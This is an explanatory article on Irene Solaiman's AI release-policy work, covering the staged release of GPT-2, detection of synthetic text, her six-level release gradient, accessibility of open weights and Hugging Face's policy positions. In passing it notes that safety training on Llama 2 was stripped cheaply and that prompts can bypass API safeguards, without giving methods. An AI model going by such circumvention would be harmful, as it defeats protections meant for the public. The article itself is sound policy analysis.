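# Irene Solaiman on staged release, degrees of openness and the social impact of generative AI

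## Solaiman's career and the staged release of GPT-2

Irene Solaiman is an American researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) policy. She works on the release of generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other media. This includes who should get to use a system, how much of it they should get, and what its developer should learn about its effects on people before release. The OECD's profile *Irene Solaiman* lists a bachelor's in international relations from the University of Maryland and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School. At OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, she led public policy and, according to FWD50's conference biography *Irene Solaiman*, started the company's research on bias and social impact.

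She then spent almost a year on AI policy at the property company Zillow. In April 2022 she joined Hugging Face, whose website lets anyone share and download AI models and datasets. Her title in December 2023 was head of global policy, according to SCAI's *Irene SOLAIMAN* (2023), a page from a Singapore AI conference. Since 2025 she has been chief policy officer. The chip maker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

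Her published work on release begins with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and took nine months to publish in full.

### Weights, sizes and kinds of access

A language model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and by doing this repeatedly it can write whole paragraphs. It computes its predictions from a very large set of numbers learned in training, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The number of weights, or parameter count, is a rough measure of a model's size. GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, choosing pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted up.

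A developer can let other people use a model by publishing its weights, which makes it an open-weight model, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and offer an API, an interface through which outside software sends text to the model and gets text back. This lets the developer monitor what users do and cut some of them off.

Much of the worry about published weights comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. For instance, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and got a model that wrote product reviews for a given star rating and category. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do the same with any text, without needing permission.

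### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and in the same post declined to release most of it. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. So it published the smallest version, with a technical paper and the code for generating text, and withheld the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model themselves, but believed that withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss it.

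In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not use the phrase "staged release" or give a schedule for the larger models. It introduced the phrase in a May update, which described the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to study the effects. Later accounts in which the company chose a staged process from the start make the plan look a little tidier than it was.

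| Month in 2019 | Largest size available | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Dataset of outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on the release, a model legal agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and documentation, a stronger detector |

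(OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The May release included a dataset of GPT-2 outputs, with about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and generation setting. It covered the two models OpenAI had not yet released, so outsiders could study how the largest GPT-2 wrote without being able to run it. OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one, but believed that many groups could already train something as good.

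OpenAI made the decision to withhold the model, and Solaiman's name is on neither the February post nor the May update. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the release process and the evidence OpenAI gathered during it. The report lists its fifteen authors in descending order of contribution, with Solaiman first. Nine of them worked at OpenAI, and most of the rest came from the outside groups whose studies the report draws on. The report is therefore best read as a company's account of its own decision, with Solaiman as the main contributor.

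### Work between the releases

The pauses were meant to produce information, and some of it came from four partners that got early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written news, the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre studied extremist misuse, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. The partners got access through a legal agreement, a secure interface to the model, or both.

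The agreement shows what this kind of gating (giving access only to selected users) involves in practice. A partner could use the model only for research purposes named in the contract, and could not pass it on or make money from it. The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submission. Publication required OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The contract set a low cap on OpenAI's liability and no cap on the partner's. A developer has good reason to check that a paper would not help people abuse its model. However, the partners were supplying evidence on whether GPT-2 was fit to release, and OpenAI could hold back their papers.

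OpenAI also went looking for misuse. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns, and they sorted the people they were worried about into three tiers:

- people with little skill and few resources, who may be ideologically driven or merely curious;
- people with moderate programming skill, able to build a product such as a spam tool;
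- advanced persistent threats, the security trade's name for highly skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-backed hackers.

On the forums, they found some users discussing misuse of GPT-2 after the February headlines, but these users seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had seen people discuss using GPT-2 to help with spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for doing it. They concluded that the lower tiers posed a less immediate threat than OpenAI had first thought. Top-tier groups are "notoriously difficult to monitor", according to the report, and OpenAI left most of that work to governments and specialist firms, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

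Along with the models, OpenAI published a model card, a short public document on a model's intended uses, limits and known biases. The card drew on some early in-house probes of GPT-2's biases.

### How convincing the text was

The Cornell work bears most directly on the decision to release the largest model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch first tested hand-picked samples. They had GPT-2 continue the opening of a real *New York Times* article 20 times at each model size, and kept the three or four most readable versions. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article.

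Hand-picking stories makes a model look better than it is, though, and somebody running a spam operation would not bother to do it. So Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which a program cleaned up the text and no human chose among the stories. Each model generated 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

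The mean credibility scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Only the first increase was statistically significant. Many readers complained that they could not follow the story's logic, and quite a few suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written it. Readers also tended to explain mistakes away. Some noticed errors or missing sources but still rated the story as credible because it sounded plausible.

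OpenAI cited these scores in November as a reason to release the 1.5-billion model, since it seemed to add so little. The scores are weak evidence for that. With 200 readers per model, a gap that misses statistical significance may still be real, and Kreps and McCain expected this one to become significant with more respondents. The full model also got top marks on all three ratings from 19 readers, against 14 for the 774-million model. Every story was about the same ship. The choice of baseline matters too, because comparing each model with the one just before it can make every gain look small. OpenAI had itself released the 774-million model in August, and measured from the 355-million model, the full model's gain is 0.84 points instead of 0.19.

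The partners also examined what people might do with the weights after release. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings, and the resulting text kept fairly consistently to the ideology of its source.

### Why a 95% detector is not enough

OpenAI tested whether software could detect synthetic text that readers might miss. Its first detector was very simple, using the frequencies of words and word pairs to classify passages as written by a person or by GPT-2. Half the test passages were synthetic, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model and 74% accurate on text from the largest. Larger models produce text that is more like human writing, which makes it harder to detect from word frequencies.

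Detection accuracy also depends on how the model is set up. Detection was easier when GPT-2 was limited to its 40 most likely next words, a common setting that produces safer, duller prose. The same detector was then 97% accurate on the smallest model's output and 93% on the largest's. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews made detection harder, lowering accuracy to 76%.

For the November release, the team built a stronger detector on RoBERTa, a language model made to analyse text rather than write it. They fine-tuned it on human and GPT-2 writing, and it identified the largest model's output with about 95% accuracy. It was most accurate on longer passages, passing 90% at roughly 70 English words.

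When synthetic texts are rare, a detector with 95% accuracy wrongly flags more human texts than it catches synthetic ones. Suppose a website receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are synthetic, and the detector gets 5% of each kind wrong. It catches 95 of the synthetic texts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only about one in six of the 590 flagged texts is synthetic, and people wrote the rest. With an error rate of 0.1%, the detector would catch practically all the synthetic texts and wrongly flag about 10 human ones. This is why OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%. In November the company judged its own detector too weak to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgement and metadata, such as how fast an account posts or how many accounts share an internet address.

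The calculation gives the same result in 2026 for any detector with similar error rates, and the text it must now detect comes from models that write far better than GPT-2.

### The quarrel over withholding it

Many researchers disliked the February decision from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia and a professor at Caltech, told OpenAI's Jack Clark on Twitter that the company was hyping its work, spreading fear and hindering efforts to reproduce the work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University mocked the press coverage as mass hysteria.

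In hindsight, the charge that OpenAI hyped GPT-2 looks half right. The Cornell readers believed much of what GPT-2 wrote, so the capability was real. But OpenAI warned of danger before it had much evidence, and its own monitoring later suggested that media attention had prompted the discussion of misuse on the forums.

The complaint that staged release disadvantaged academics has held up better. University groups seldom had the computing power to train a model of this size, so they depended on someone publishing the weights. Between releases, only a handful of partners had the larger models. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that private sharing should not do excessive harm to researchers with limited computing resources. They suggest vetting researchers once for access to several models instead of negotiating each contract separately. That would have made access easier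 to arrange, but it would not have helped researchers who were rejected.

Then students started to rebuild the model. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, announced a plan to publish a replica but dropped it after talking with other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, went ahead in August 2019 and published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to prove that they could. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. The replications show that secrecy delayed others only briefly, but they hardly refute OpenAI's reasoning in its February post, which had anticipated them. According to the report, hiding the largest model was no longer a workable strategy once the smaller ones and a description of the method were public.

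OpenAI answered that, although other organisations had released larger models between August and November, it continued its staged release so that developers of future, more powerful models would have a complete test case. This is a better argument than the original one because it does not depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous. It is better to try out partner contracts and misuse monitoring before a dangerous model exists. But a test should be able to fail, and it is hard to say what would have counted as failure here. OpenAI said in August that findings from a partner, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plans, but it set no threshold for either.

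### GROVER and the case for releasing generators

Researchers who took the danger seriously raised a different objection. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had built GROVER, a model much like GPT-2 that specialised in fake news. Its largest version recognised text from itself and other GROVER models 92% of the time. Zellers's team argued that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself, so developers should release large ones. The team also held back its own largest models at first and gave other researchers early access.

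Solaiman and colleagues replied that releasing a generator also enables the misuse, and that the defences it makes possible are imperfect. They also answered with an experiment in which RoBERTa, which is not built to write text, was consistently a better detector than a GPT-2 of equal size when both were fine-tuned for the task. If that holds generally, a defender mostly needs samples of a generator's output to train on, and OpenAI had been releasing those since May.

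Their own results also give Zellers's side some support. Detection got worse after the generator was fine-tuned, and a fixed set of samples from the original model cannot cover every variant an attacker might make. To prepare for those variants, a defender has to make some, which requires the weights. Neither side had measured whether a release helps defenders more than it helps attackers, which would settle the matter.

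### Did staging prevent misuse?

The November report gave three reasons for publishing the full model: its many beneficial uses, minimal evidence of planned misuse, and lessons learned about detection and bias. The evidence is not enough to conclude that staged release worked.

Staging may explain why OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, but the model may also have been too clumsy to be worth abusing. The report offers some support for the second explanation, noting that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages out of the model without a lot of human supervision. Misuse may also have gone unseen, since OpenAI watched public forums, where amateurs talk, and the authors say their findings do not rule out work by criminal groups or states. They expected staging to affect mainly the low and middle tiers of malicious actors in any case.

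The Brown students' replica is a rough comparison. It was a similar model released all at once, and OpenAI, which kept monitoring through to November, still found no significant move towards misuse. Three months is a short time and the monitoring had the same blind spots as before, so this is only weak evidence that staging was not the cause of the lack of observed misuse.

Still, outsiders used the nine-month delay to run studies that would otherwise have come after the release or not at all, and at least one of them, Cornell's, informed the final decision. But the team lacked a way to turn such findings into a decision. Solaiman and colleagues say that they found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and they call for a principled framework for doing so. Solaiman later worked on such a framework herself.

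## Degrees of openness: the release gradient and the access framework

The GPT-2 team had called for a principled way to weigh a release before making it. That requires knowing the options, which public debate mostly reduced to "open" and "closed". Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems with every part public. She was the sole author, and Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models, funded the paper.

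### Six levels of access

Solaiman drew the levels from generative systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Broadly, each step toward openness gives outsiders more access to the system and leaves the developer with less control.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to publish, if anything | Everything | Gopher (DeepMind) |
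| Gradual or staged | Use the parts released so far | The timing of the rest | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Type a request into an app or website and get an output | The weights, the filters and who may use the system | Midjourney |
| API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune the model | The same, plus usage limits and logs | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | Unreleased parts, such as training data | OPT-175B (Meta) |
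| Fully open | Also inspect the data and code, and try to rebuild the model | Very little | BLOOM (BigScience) |

At the closed end, the public may not know that a system exists. A developer that announces its system also chooses which samples to show. The makers of an image generator, for instance, might show only animals and human silhouettes, and outsiders could not learn from these samples how it depicts different groups of people.

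Hosted access and API access both keep the weights on the developer's servers, but an API lets researchers test a model with software instead of typing into a box. EleutherAI, a collective that builds open models, used its testing software to work out the parameter counts of GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. At the other end of the gradient, downloadable and fully open models differ in what comes with the weights. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, developed BLOOM in public and released its components along with the model.

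Staging fits awkwardly in this list because it is a schedule, whereas the other five levels are states a system can be in. Solaiman placed each system by its original release method, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, has a similar table without a staged level and treats staging as a way to reduce risk. It also separates open systems by licence, and puts BLOOM one row short of fully open because its licence forbids certain uses. Solaiman discussed the licence elsewhere in her paper, but her top level depends only on whether people can get the components.

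### Gating, and what a release contains

Gating is a separate choice from the level of access. A developer can open a hosted model, an API or a download to everyone or only to approved testers. The exception is a fully open system, which by definition cannot be gated.

Gating works much better when the developer hosts the model than when users download it. A developer that hosts its model can cut off a user who breaks the rules, but a researcher who has downloaded the weights can send them to a colleague. Solaiman still thinks gating downloads is worthwhile because it creates some obstacle. But she also points out that whoever controls the gating decides who gets access, which adds to the developer's power.

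She then divides the things a developer might release into three overlapping groups:

- the model itself, meaning the weights and the ability to query, adapt or examine it;
- components for risk analysis, such as training data, evaluation results and information about the workers who rated the model's outputs;
- components for replication, such as training code, configuration settings and a technical paper on the training process.

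Nobody can rebuild the same model from the replication components alone, because the training data is in the risk-analysis group. Developers may withhold data because it raises privacy or copyright problems, and training code because it could help a competitor or someone who wants to build a harmful system.

### Power against risk

The paper's main tradeoff is between spreading power and controlling risk. Few organisations have the data, computing power and commercial reach to build and deploy large systems. If they keep those systems closed, they alone decide how the systems behave, and people in other countries get products shaped by values they had no say in. Opening a system spreads that power and lets outsiders look for faults, but it also makes misuse harder to stop.

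Openness allows outside scrutiny, which can reduce risk and partly offset the risk that openness adds. A bias that a closed company misses may be obvious to the people it affects. Keeping a system closed also doesn't guarantee safety, because attackers can exploit some systems just by sending queries.

Solaiman lists many safeguards. Developers can publish documentation, limit how much each user generates, filter requests, hard-code safe answers, watermark outputs, encrypt weights, build detectors and fine-tune on values-targeted datasets. They can also pay outsiders to report flaws, require user accounts, set rules of conduct and attach licences that prohibit some uses. But she writes that "no one control can serve as a panacea" and gives examples of their limits. The safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion mainly blocked sexual images and let through violence and gore. Filters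 that block sensitive topics can also block any mention of a minority group. Suing someone for breaking a licence takes time and money.

Many of these safeguards also require the model to run on a server the developer controls. Once people run the model on their own computers, the developer can't limit usage or log requests, and users can remove the filters. Combining several safeguards is sensible for any release, but it is hardest for downloadable models because the fewest safeguards still work on them.

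### The Stable Diffusion leak

Stability AI tried a staged release of Stable Diffusion in 2022. It began with a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

According to Solaiman, substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so 12 days was not much use. The leak also skipped every remaining stage. OpenAI could reconsider its plans between GPT-2 releases because the larger weights had not leaked. Staged release therefore depends on keeping the weights secure, and each partner who receives them early for research is another place they can leak from.

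### From closing to opening

Solaiman found that developers released their systems fairly openly until GPT-2 and then became more restrictive. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters still tended to be open, while large companies usually kept their more powerful models closed. The number of closed systems rose sharply after 2021, with the most coming from Google and DeepMind. Her sample was not exhaustive and left out fine-tuned models, but the pattern fits what large companies said about risk and competition at the time.

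The link between how powerful a model is and how closed it is has weakened since 2022. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), open-weight models and the organisations making them have multiplied faster than their closed equivalents since 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 with performance close to that of leading closed models, and OpenAI released its first open-weight models since GPT-2 that August. By July 2026, OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) was describing Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a challenger to the best frontier model. However, most of these releases are downloadable rather than fully open, because their makers withhold the training data and code.

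### Available is not the same as accessible

Publishing a model's weights does not mean that people can use them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability, whether a component has been released, from accessibility, whether people can use it in practice. Solaiman is the first author, and her co-authors include Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. According to a note in the paper, the co-authors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

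They break accessibility down along three axes:

- Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to store, run or adapt a system.
- Technical usability covers chat windows, APIs, software tools, speed, the skill a user needs, and any restrictions by age or country.
- Utility is whether the system offers what a user needs, such as their language, image input or room for long documents.

Their worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill 810 GB of memory. To handle the longest text it accepts, about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model needs another 123 GB to store intermediate results so that they need not be recomputed. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory and cost about $25,000 in early 2025, so a user would need 12 of them to hold the total of 933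 GB, at a cost of $300,000 before buying the server. Electricity would add about $13,000 a year at average US prices if the chips ran constantly.

There are cheaper ways to do it. Storing each weight in 8 bits cuts the requirement to eight chips and $200,000, perhaps with some loss of quality. Renting eight chips at Hugging Face's lowest price came to $1,584 a day, which passes the purchase price of the chips in a little over four months. The paper's appendix works this out as $18.34 per million input tokens, but that looks like a slip. Its own figure of $0.0917 per 500 tokens comes to about $183 per million. (A server that handles many requests at once would do far better than either figure suggests.)

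Most people would instead pay another company to run the model. Third parties charged about $5 per million input tokens for Llama, while Anthropic charged $3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, so the closed model was more accessible by price. Somebody using Llama through a third party's API also has only API access on the gradient, and the company providing it can log requests and cut users off.

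A closed model with a free chat window is even easier to use. In a May 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman asked her audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves. Far fewer had hosted one. Her example of the danger was the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 after working on his plan with ChatGPT. Without blaming the model in particular, she argued that someone without technical skills could use it easily, whereas Llama 405B was too expensive even for many researchers.

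Solaiman and colleagues compared Llama and Claude with DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4, and concluded that similar considerations apply to open and closed models. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the prices in the comparison are out of date, but anyone can redo the calculation for a current model.

### One line for many parts

The most common objection to the gradient is that a single line cannot describe a system with many parts. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) rated 46 systems as open, partial or closed on each of 14 features, including data, documentation, licence and means of access. They found many companies calling their systems "open source" after releasing little besides the weights, a practice they call open-washing. They argue that if a regulator judged openness by one feature, companies would open that feature and hide the rest.

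Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) later turned this work into the European Open Source AI Index, which now uses 15 features. They credit Solaiman's gradient as one of the index's roots, but treat openness as having several dimensions, like press freedom, rather than one, like temperature.

Other schemes also grade the parts separately:

- *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) gives separate grades for code and data, based partly on what each licence allows, and applies them to 45 language models.
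- The Model Openness Framework, which *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) summarises, has three tiers (open model, open tooling and open science) and checks both which components are available and how permissive their licences are.
- The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) combines its component scores into one number. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI scored 89 at launch, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67.

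Solaiman conceded in 2023 that her gradient "does not fully capture the nuance" of a release's many components, and the 2025 paper examines components one by one. The critics are right that a scientist who wants to check a model's training data learns little from the word "downloadable". But the gradient is still a good measure of how much control the developer has kept over the model. A combined score can be a poor measure of that control, and it shares the gradient's original problem, because a score of 67 does not show which parts are missing.

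### Do the levels predict risk?

The release gradient is only loosely related to how dangerous a system is, because it describes how people get access to the system rather than what the system can do. A strong model behind a chat window can help someone plan an attack, which makes it more dangerous than a weak model that is fully open but almost harmless. Solaiman and colleagues treat performance on dangerous tasks as a separate consideration, so estimating danger with either framework also requires testing what the system can do.

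The steps also differ in size. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws a similar spectrum with a break where weights become public. After that point, the developer no longer controls the copies people hold, whereas moving from a hosted app to an API changes much less.

One rival approach is to measure marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a better question than where a model sits on the release gradient, but it is hard to answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up. If each of ten releases makes some attack 5% easier than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they make the attack 63% easier.

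Under structured access, an idea from the researcher Toby Shevlane, a developer offers a model only through an interface it can monitor and close. Solaiman considers API access well suited to this because it allows research that the developer can still track. The approach does little about concentrated power, though, because the developer still chooses who gets access.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, object that gradients and structured access both describe choices a developer makes. They want regulators to sort systems into three tiers by capability, purpose and safety, with open weights for teaching models and no public weights for frontier models. They cite research in which people removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. This is a strong argument against relying only on tests of the original model,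 since those tests reveal little about how altered copies behave. But their own scheme cannot control a powerful model once a developer in any country has published the weights.

The access framework does help with the narrower question of who could misuse a given model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models concentrates their misuse risk among well-resourced actors. The Llama calculation suggests the same. But this protection weakens as hardware improves and developers make smaller versions. In early 2025, some small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could already run on a personal computer.

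### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer cannot close a model again after publishing its weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. Solaiman and colleagues claim only that deletion can reduce a model's reach. A developer who is unsure how dangerous a model is therefore has a good reason to wait, because it can still publish the weights later.

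Irreversibility also protects users. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds, according to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026). A government cannot so easily switch off a model that runs on a user's own machine. Solaiman and colleagues say one benefit of local hosting is stable access to an unchanging version, and one risk is that nobody can monitor what the user does.

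### What the access framework leaves undecided

The distinction between availability and accessibility is sound, and it has parallels outside AI. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) studied 98 concepts of openness from many disciplines and found that access sometimes means more than availability. Open-source intelligence, for example, can draw on public documents that are very hard to find. Users make a similar distinction. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models locally, found that members judge openness more by what they can do with the released weights than by formal definitions.

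The framework does not rank its variables or set thresholds for them. Nearly every entry has both benefits and risks, and the same fact often produces both. High running costs deter criminals but also shut out poor universities. Support for more languages helps the people who speak them, but also helps attackers in places where few moderators speak the language. Solaiman and colleagues leave deployers and policymakers to weigh the benefits and risks according to their own priorities. That is honest, but it means two developers could agree on every entry for the same model and still make opposite decisions.

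Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, suggest making such judgements more concrete by naming the people a release is meant to serve and asking whether they can use it. They imagine an organisation that publishes the weights, code and data of a language model for a minority dialect under a permissive licence. The release could still fail if the speakers cannot afford the hardware, do not know that they may modify the model, or lack the money and staff to maintain it. A developer could check for these problems before release. It could also ask whether likely attackers could use the model, but someone would still have to decide how much misuse to accept in return for the benefit.

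## Open-weight policy at Hugging Face and the later use of her ideas

At Hugging Face, Solaiman studies whether developers should share model weights. The company has a financial interest in their doing so because it hosts other people's models, so it is useful to distinguish her statements from the company's. Hugging Face's public list of its policy documents runs from June 2022 to March 2026. Only one entry, her November 2023 evidence to the UK House of Lords, has her name on it. The others are company filings and statements by colleagues.

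### Her evidence to the House of Lords

A Lords committee studying large language models wanted to know whether safety rules would hurt open ones. Solaiman told the peers that open source has no specific definition for language models. She said that how much of the data and code researchers need to see depends on the risk and the use. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she thought disclosure was the really important part of openness. Developers seldom publish how they decide on a release, so outsiders cannot tell what risks they considered beforehand.

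She did not argue that more openness is always better. She called risk assessment necessary before deployment and said it has to continue afterwards, because some effects, such as those on jobs, only appear once people have used a system for a while. She also wanted the government to build its own expertise and outside auditors to take part. Lord Hall of Birkenhead had asked whether such tests should be mandatory for some models, and for which ones, but she did not say which.

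Baroness Harding asked whether both camps were simply defending their commercial interests. Solaiman answered that regulators should always be somewhat sceptical of people from industry, including herself. She added that academics feared being unable to study social effects even through simple APIs. A large open model may be useless to a researcher who lacks the computing power to run it, and sending questions to a closed one may not be enough to study and reduce its biases. This is an early form of the distinction between availability and accessibility that she and her co-authors set out in 2025.

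Her answer on fine-tuning was weaker. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked how anyone can test an open model before deployment if private actors will fine-tune it later. Solaiman replied that Hugging Face can take weights down and that developers publish model cards with their early test results. But a card describes the original model, and taking weights off one website doesn't remove the altered copies people already have. She also acknowledged that model cards have no explicit content requirements.

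Two other witnesses doubted that openness helps safety as much as its supporters hope. Adriano Koshiyama, whose company Holistic AI audits AI systems, described open facial-recognition models that people were still using and nobody had fixed, although academics had found plenty of racial, gender and age bias in them. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, said that he would learn nothing from billions of weights, and that regulators should ask for specific information, such as whether the training data matches the intended use. His view is fairly close to Solaiman's emphasis on disclosure. Koshiyama's example is harder for her because disclosure had not led anyone to fix the models.

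### The company's case for open weights

In March 2024, Hugging Face (2024) answered questions from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency studying models with public weights. The filing is a company document, but it repeats Solaiman's point that available weights may not be accessible.

The company first listed when a model adds danger of any kind: it must allow a new kind of attack or make an old one cheaper, for people who could not build a tool of their own. Open weights are then riskier than an API if three further conditions hold:

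- the misuse requires fine-tuning that the API does not offer;
- software can easily recognise the harmful output as harmful;
- the API's safeguards withstand simple attempts to get round them.

The reason for the last two, which may look backwards, is that an API is safer only if its operator can see abuse and stop it. The operator can stop very little if the output is malicious code that looks like ordinary software, or if prompts can bypass the model's safeguards. Keeping the weights private then adds little safety.

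This test is more useful than asking how open a model is, because the answer can differ from one misuse to another. But as written, it doesn't account for partial protection. A filter that determined users can evade still stops those who make little effort, and an operator with logs can ban someone who keeps trying.

The company also argued that closed models do not stay unique for long. GPT-3 was available only through an API, and in 2022 other organisations released the weights of two comparable models, BLOOM and OPT. The company described research that depends on having the weights. To measure a model's energy use, for instance, researchers have to run it on hardware they control. Hugging Face's staff developed their bias tests for image generators on open models before applying them to commercial ones.

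A year later, the company's *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) stressed instead that open systems make AI more efficient, more widely adopted and more secure. The 2024 request was about dangerous uses and the 2025 request was about a national plan, so the change in emphasis does not show that anyone at the company had changed their mind.

Solaiman co-wrote a third document, a March 2026 post on the state of open-source AI, with Avijit Ghosh, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Yacine Jernite (Hugging Face, 2026). They add the argument that open-weight models can support national independence, because a government can fine-tune them on local data, under its own laws, and run them on domestic hardware instead of a foreign company's cloud. They also report that Chinese models made up 41% of the site's downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country, and that independent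 developers' share rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

These figures give some support to Solaiman's older claim that openness spreads power. However, the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, account for almost half of all downloads. *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters*, a 2024 article in *Nature*, goes further, concluding that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. Both claims can be true, because more people now adapt models and pass them on while a few large companies still dominate the development and deployment of the biggest ones.

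### Who profits

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face makes the commercial interest easier to see. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times the company's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. Such a high multiple suggests that Nvidia expects the use of open models to grow a lot.

Nvidia also gains because anyone who runs their own copy of a model needs chips, and Solaiman and her co-authors note that most open models are optimised for Nvidia's. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia hardware. He also wrote that Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site.

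Hugging Face's interest in open weights gives it little reason to look for models whose weights should stay private. That doesn't make the arguments for open weights wrong, and companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest.

### The most capable models

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, defended open release at length. Solaiman is not one of the authors, though they cite her work on evaluating social impact. They divide AI development into three stages, which they define by technology and adoption instead of dates:

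- near term, when people are exploring existing methods;
- mid term, when use is widespread and models improve along a predictable curve;
- long term, after a technical advance that brings dramatically greater capabilities.

For the first two stages, they argue that developers should release models openly but responsibly. Developers can adapt an open model to a neglected language, researchers can inspect it, and no company can withdraw it from the people who depend on it. They also examined 40 language models released between 2019 and 2023. Weights and the code to run them were about evenly split between open and closed, but training data and safety tests were mostly closed. So they want developers to publish more than weights.

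The longer version, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, finds that being unable to roll back an open model is a net negative, but that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks overall. It recommends that governments regulate harmful uses rather than development. Developers would be liable for what others do with a model only if the developers had built it to encourage misuse.

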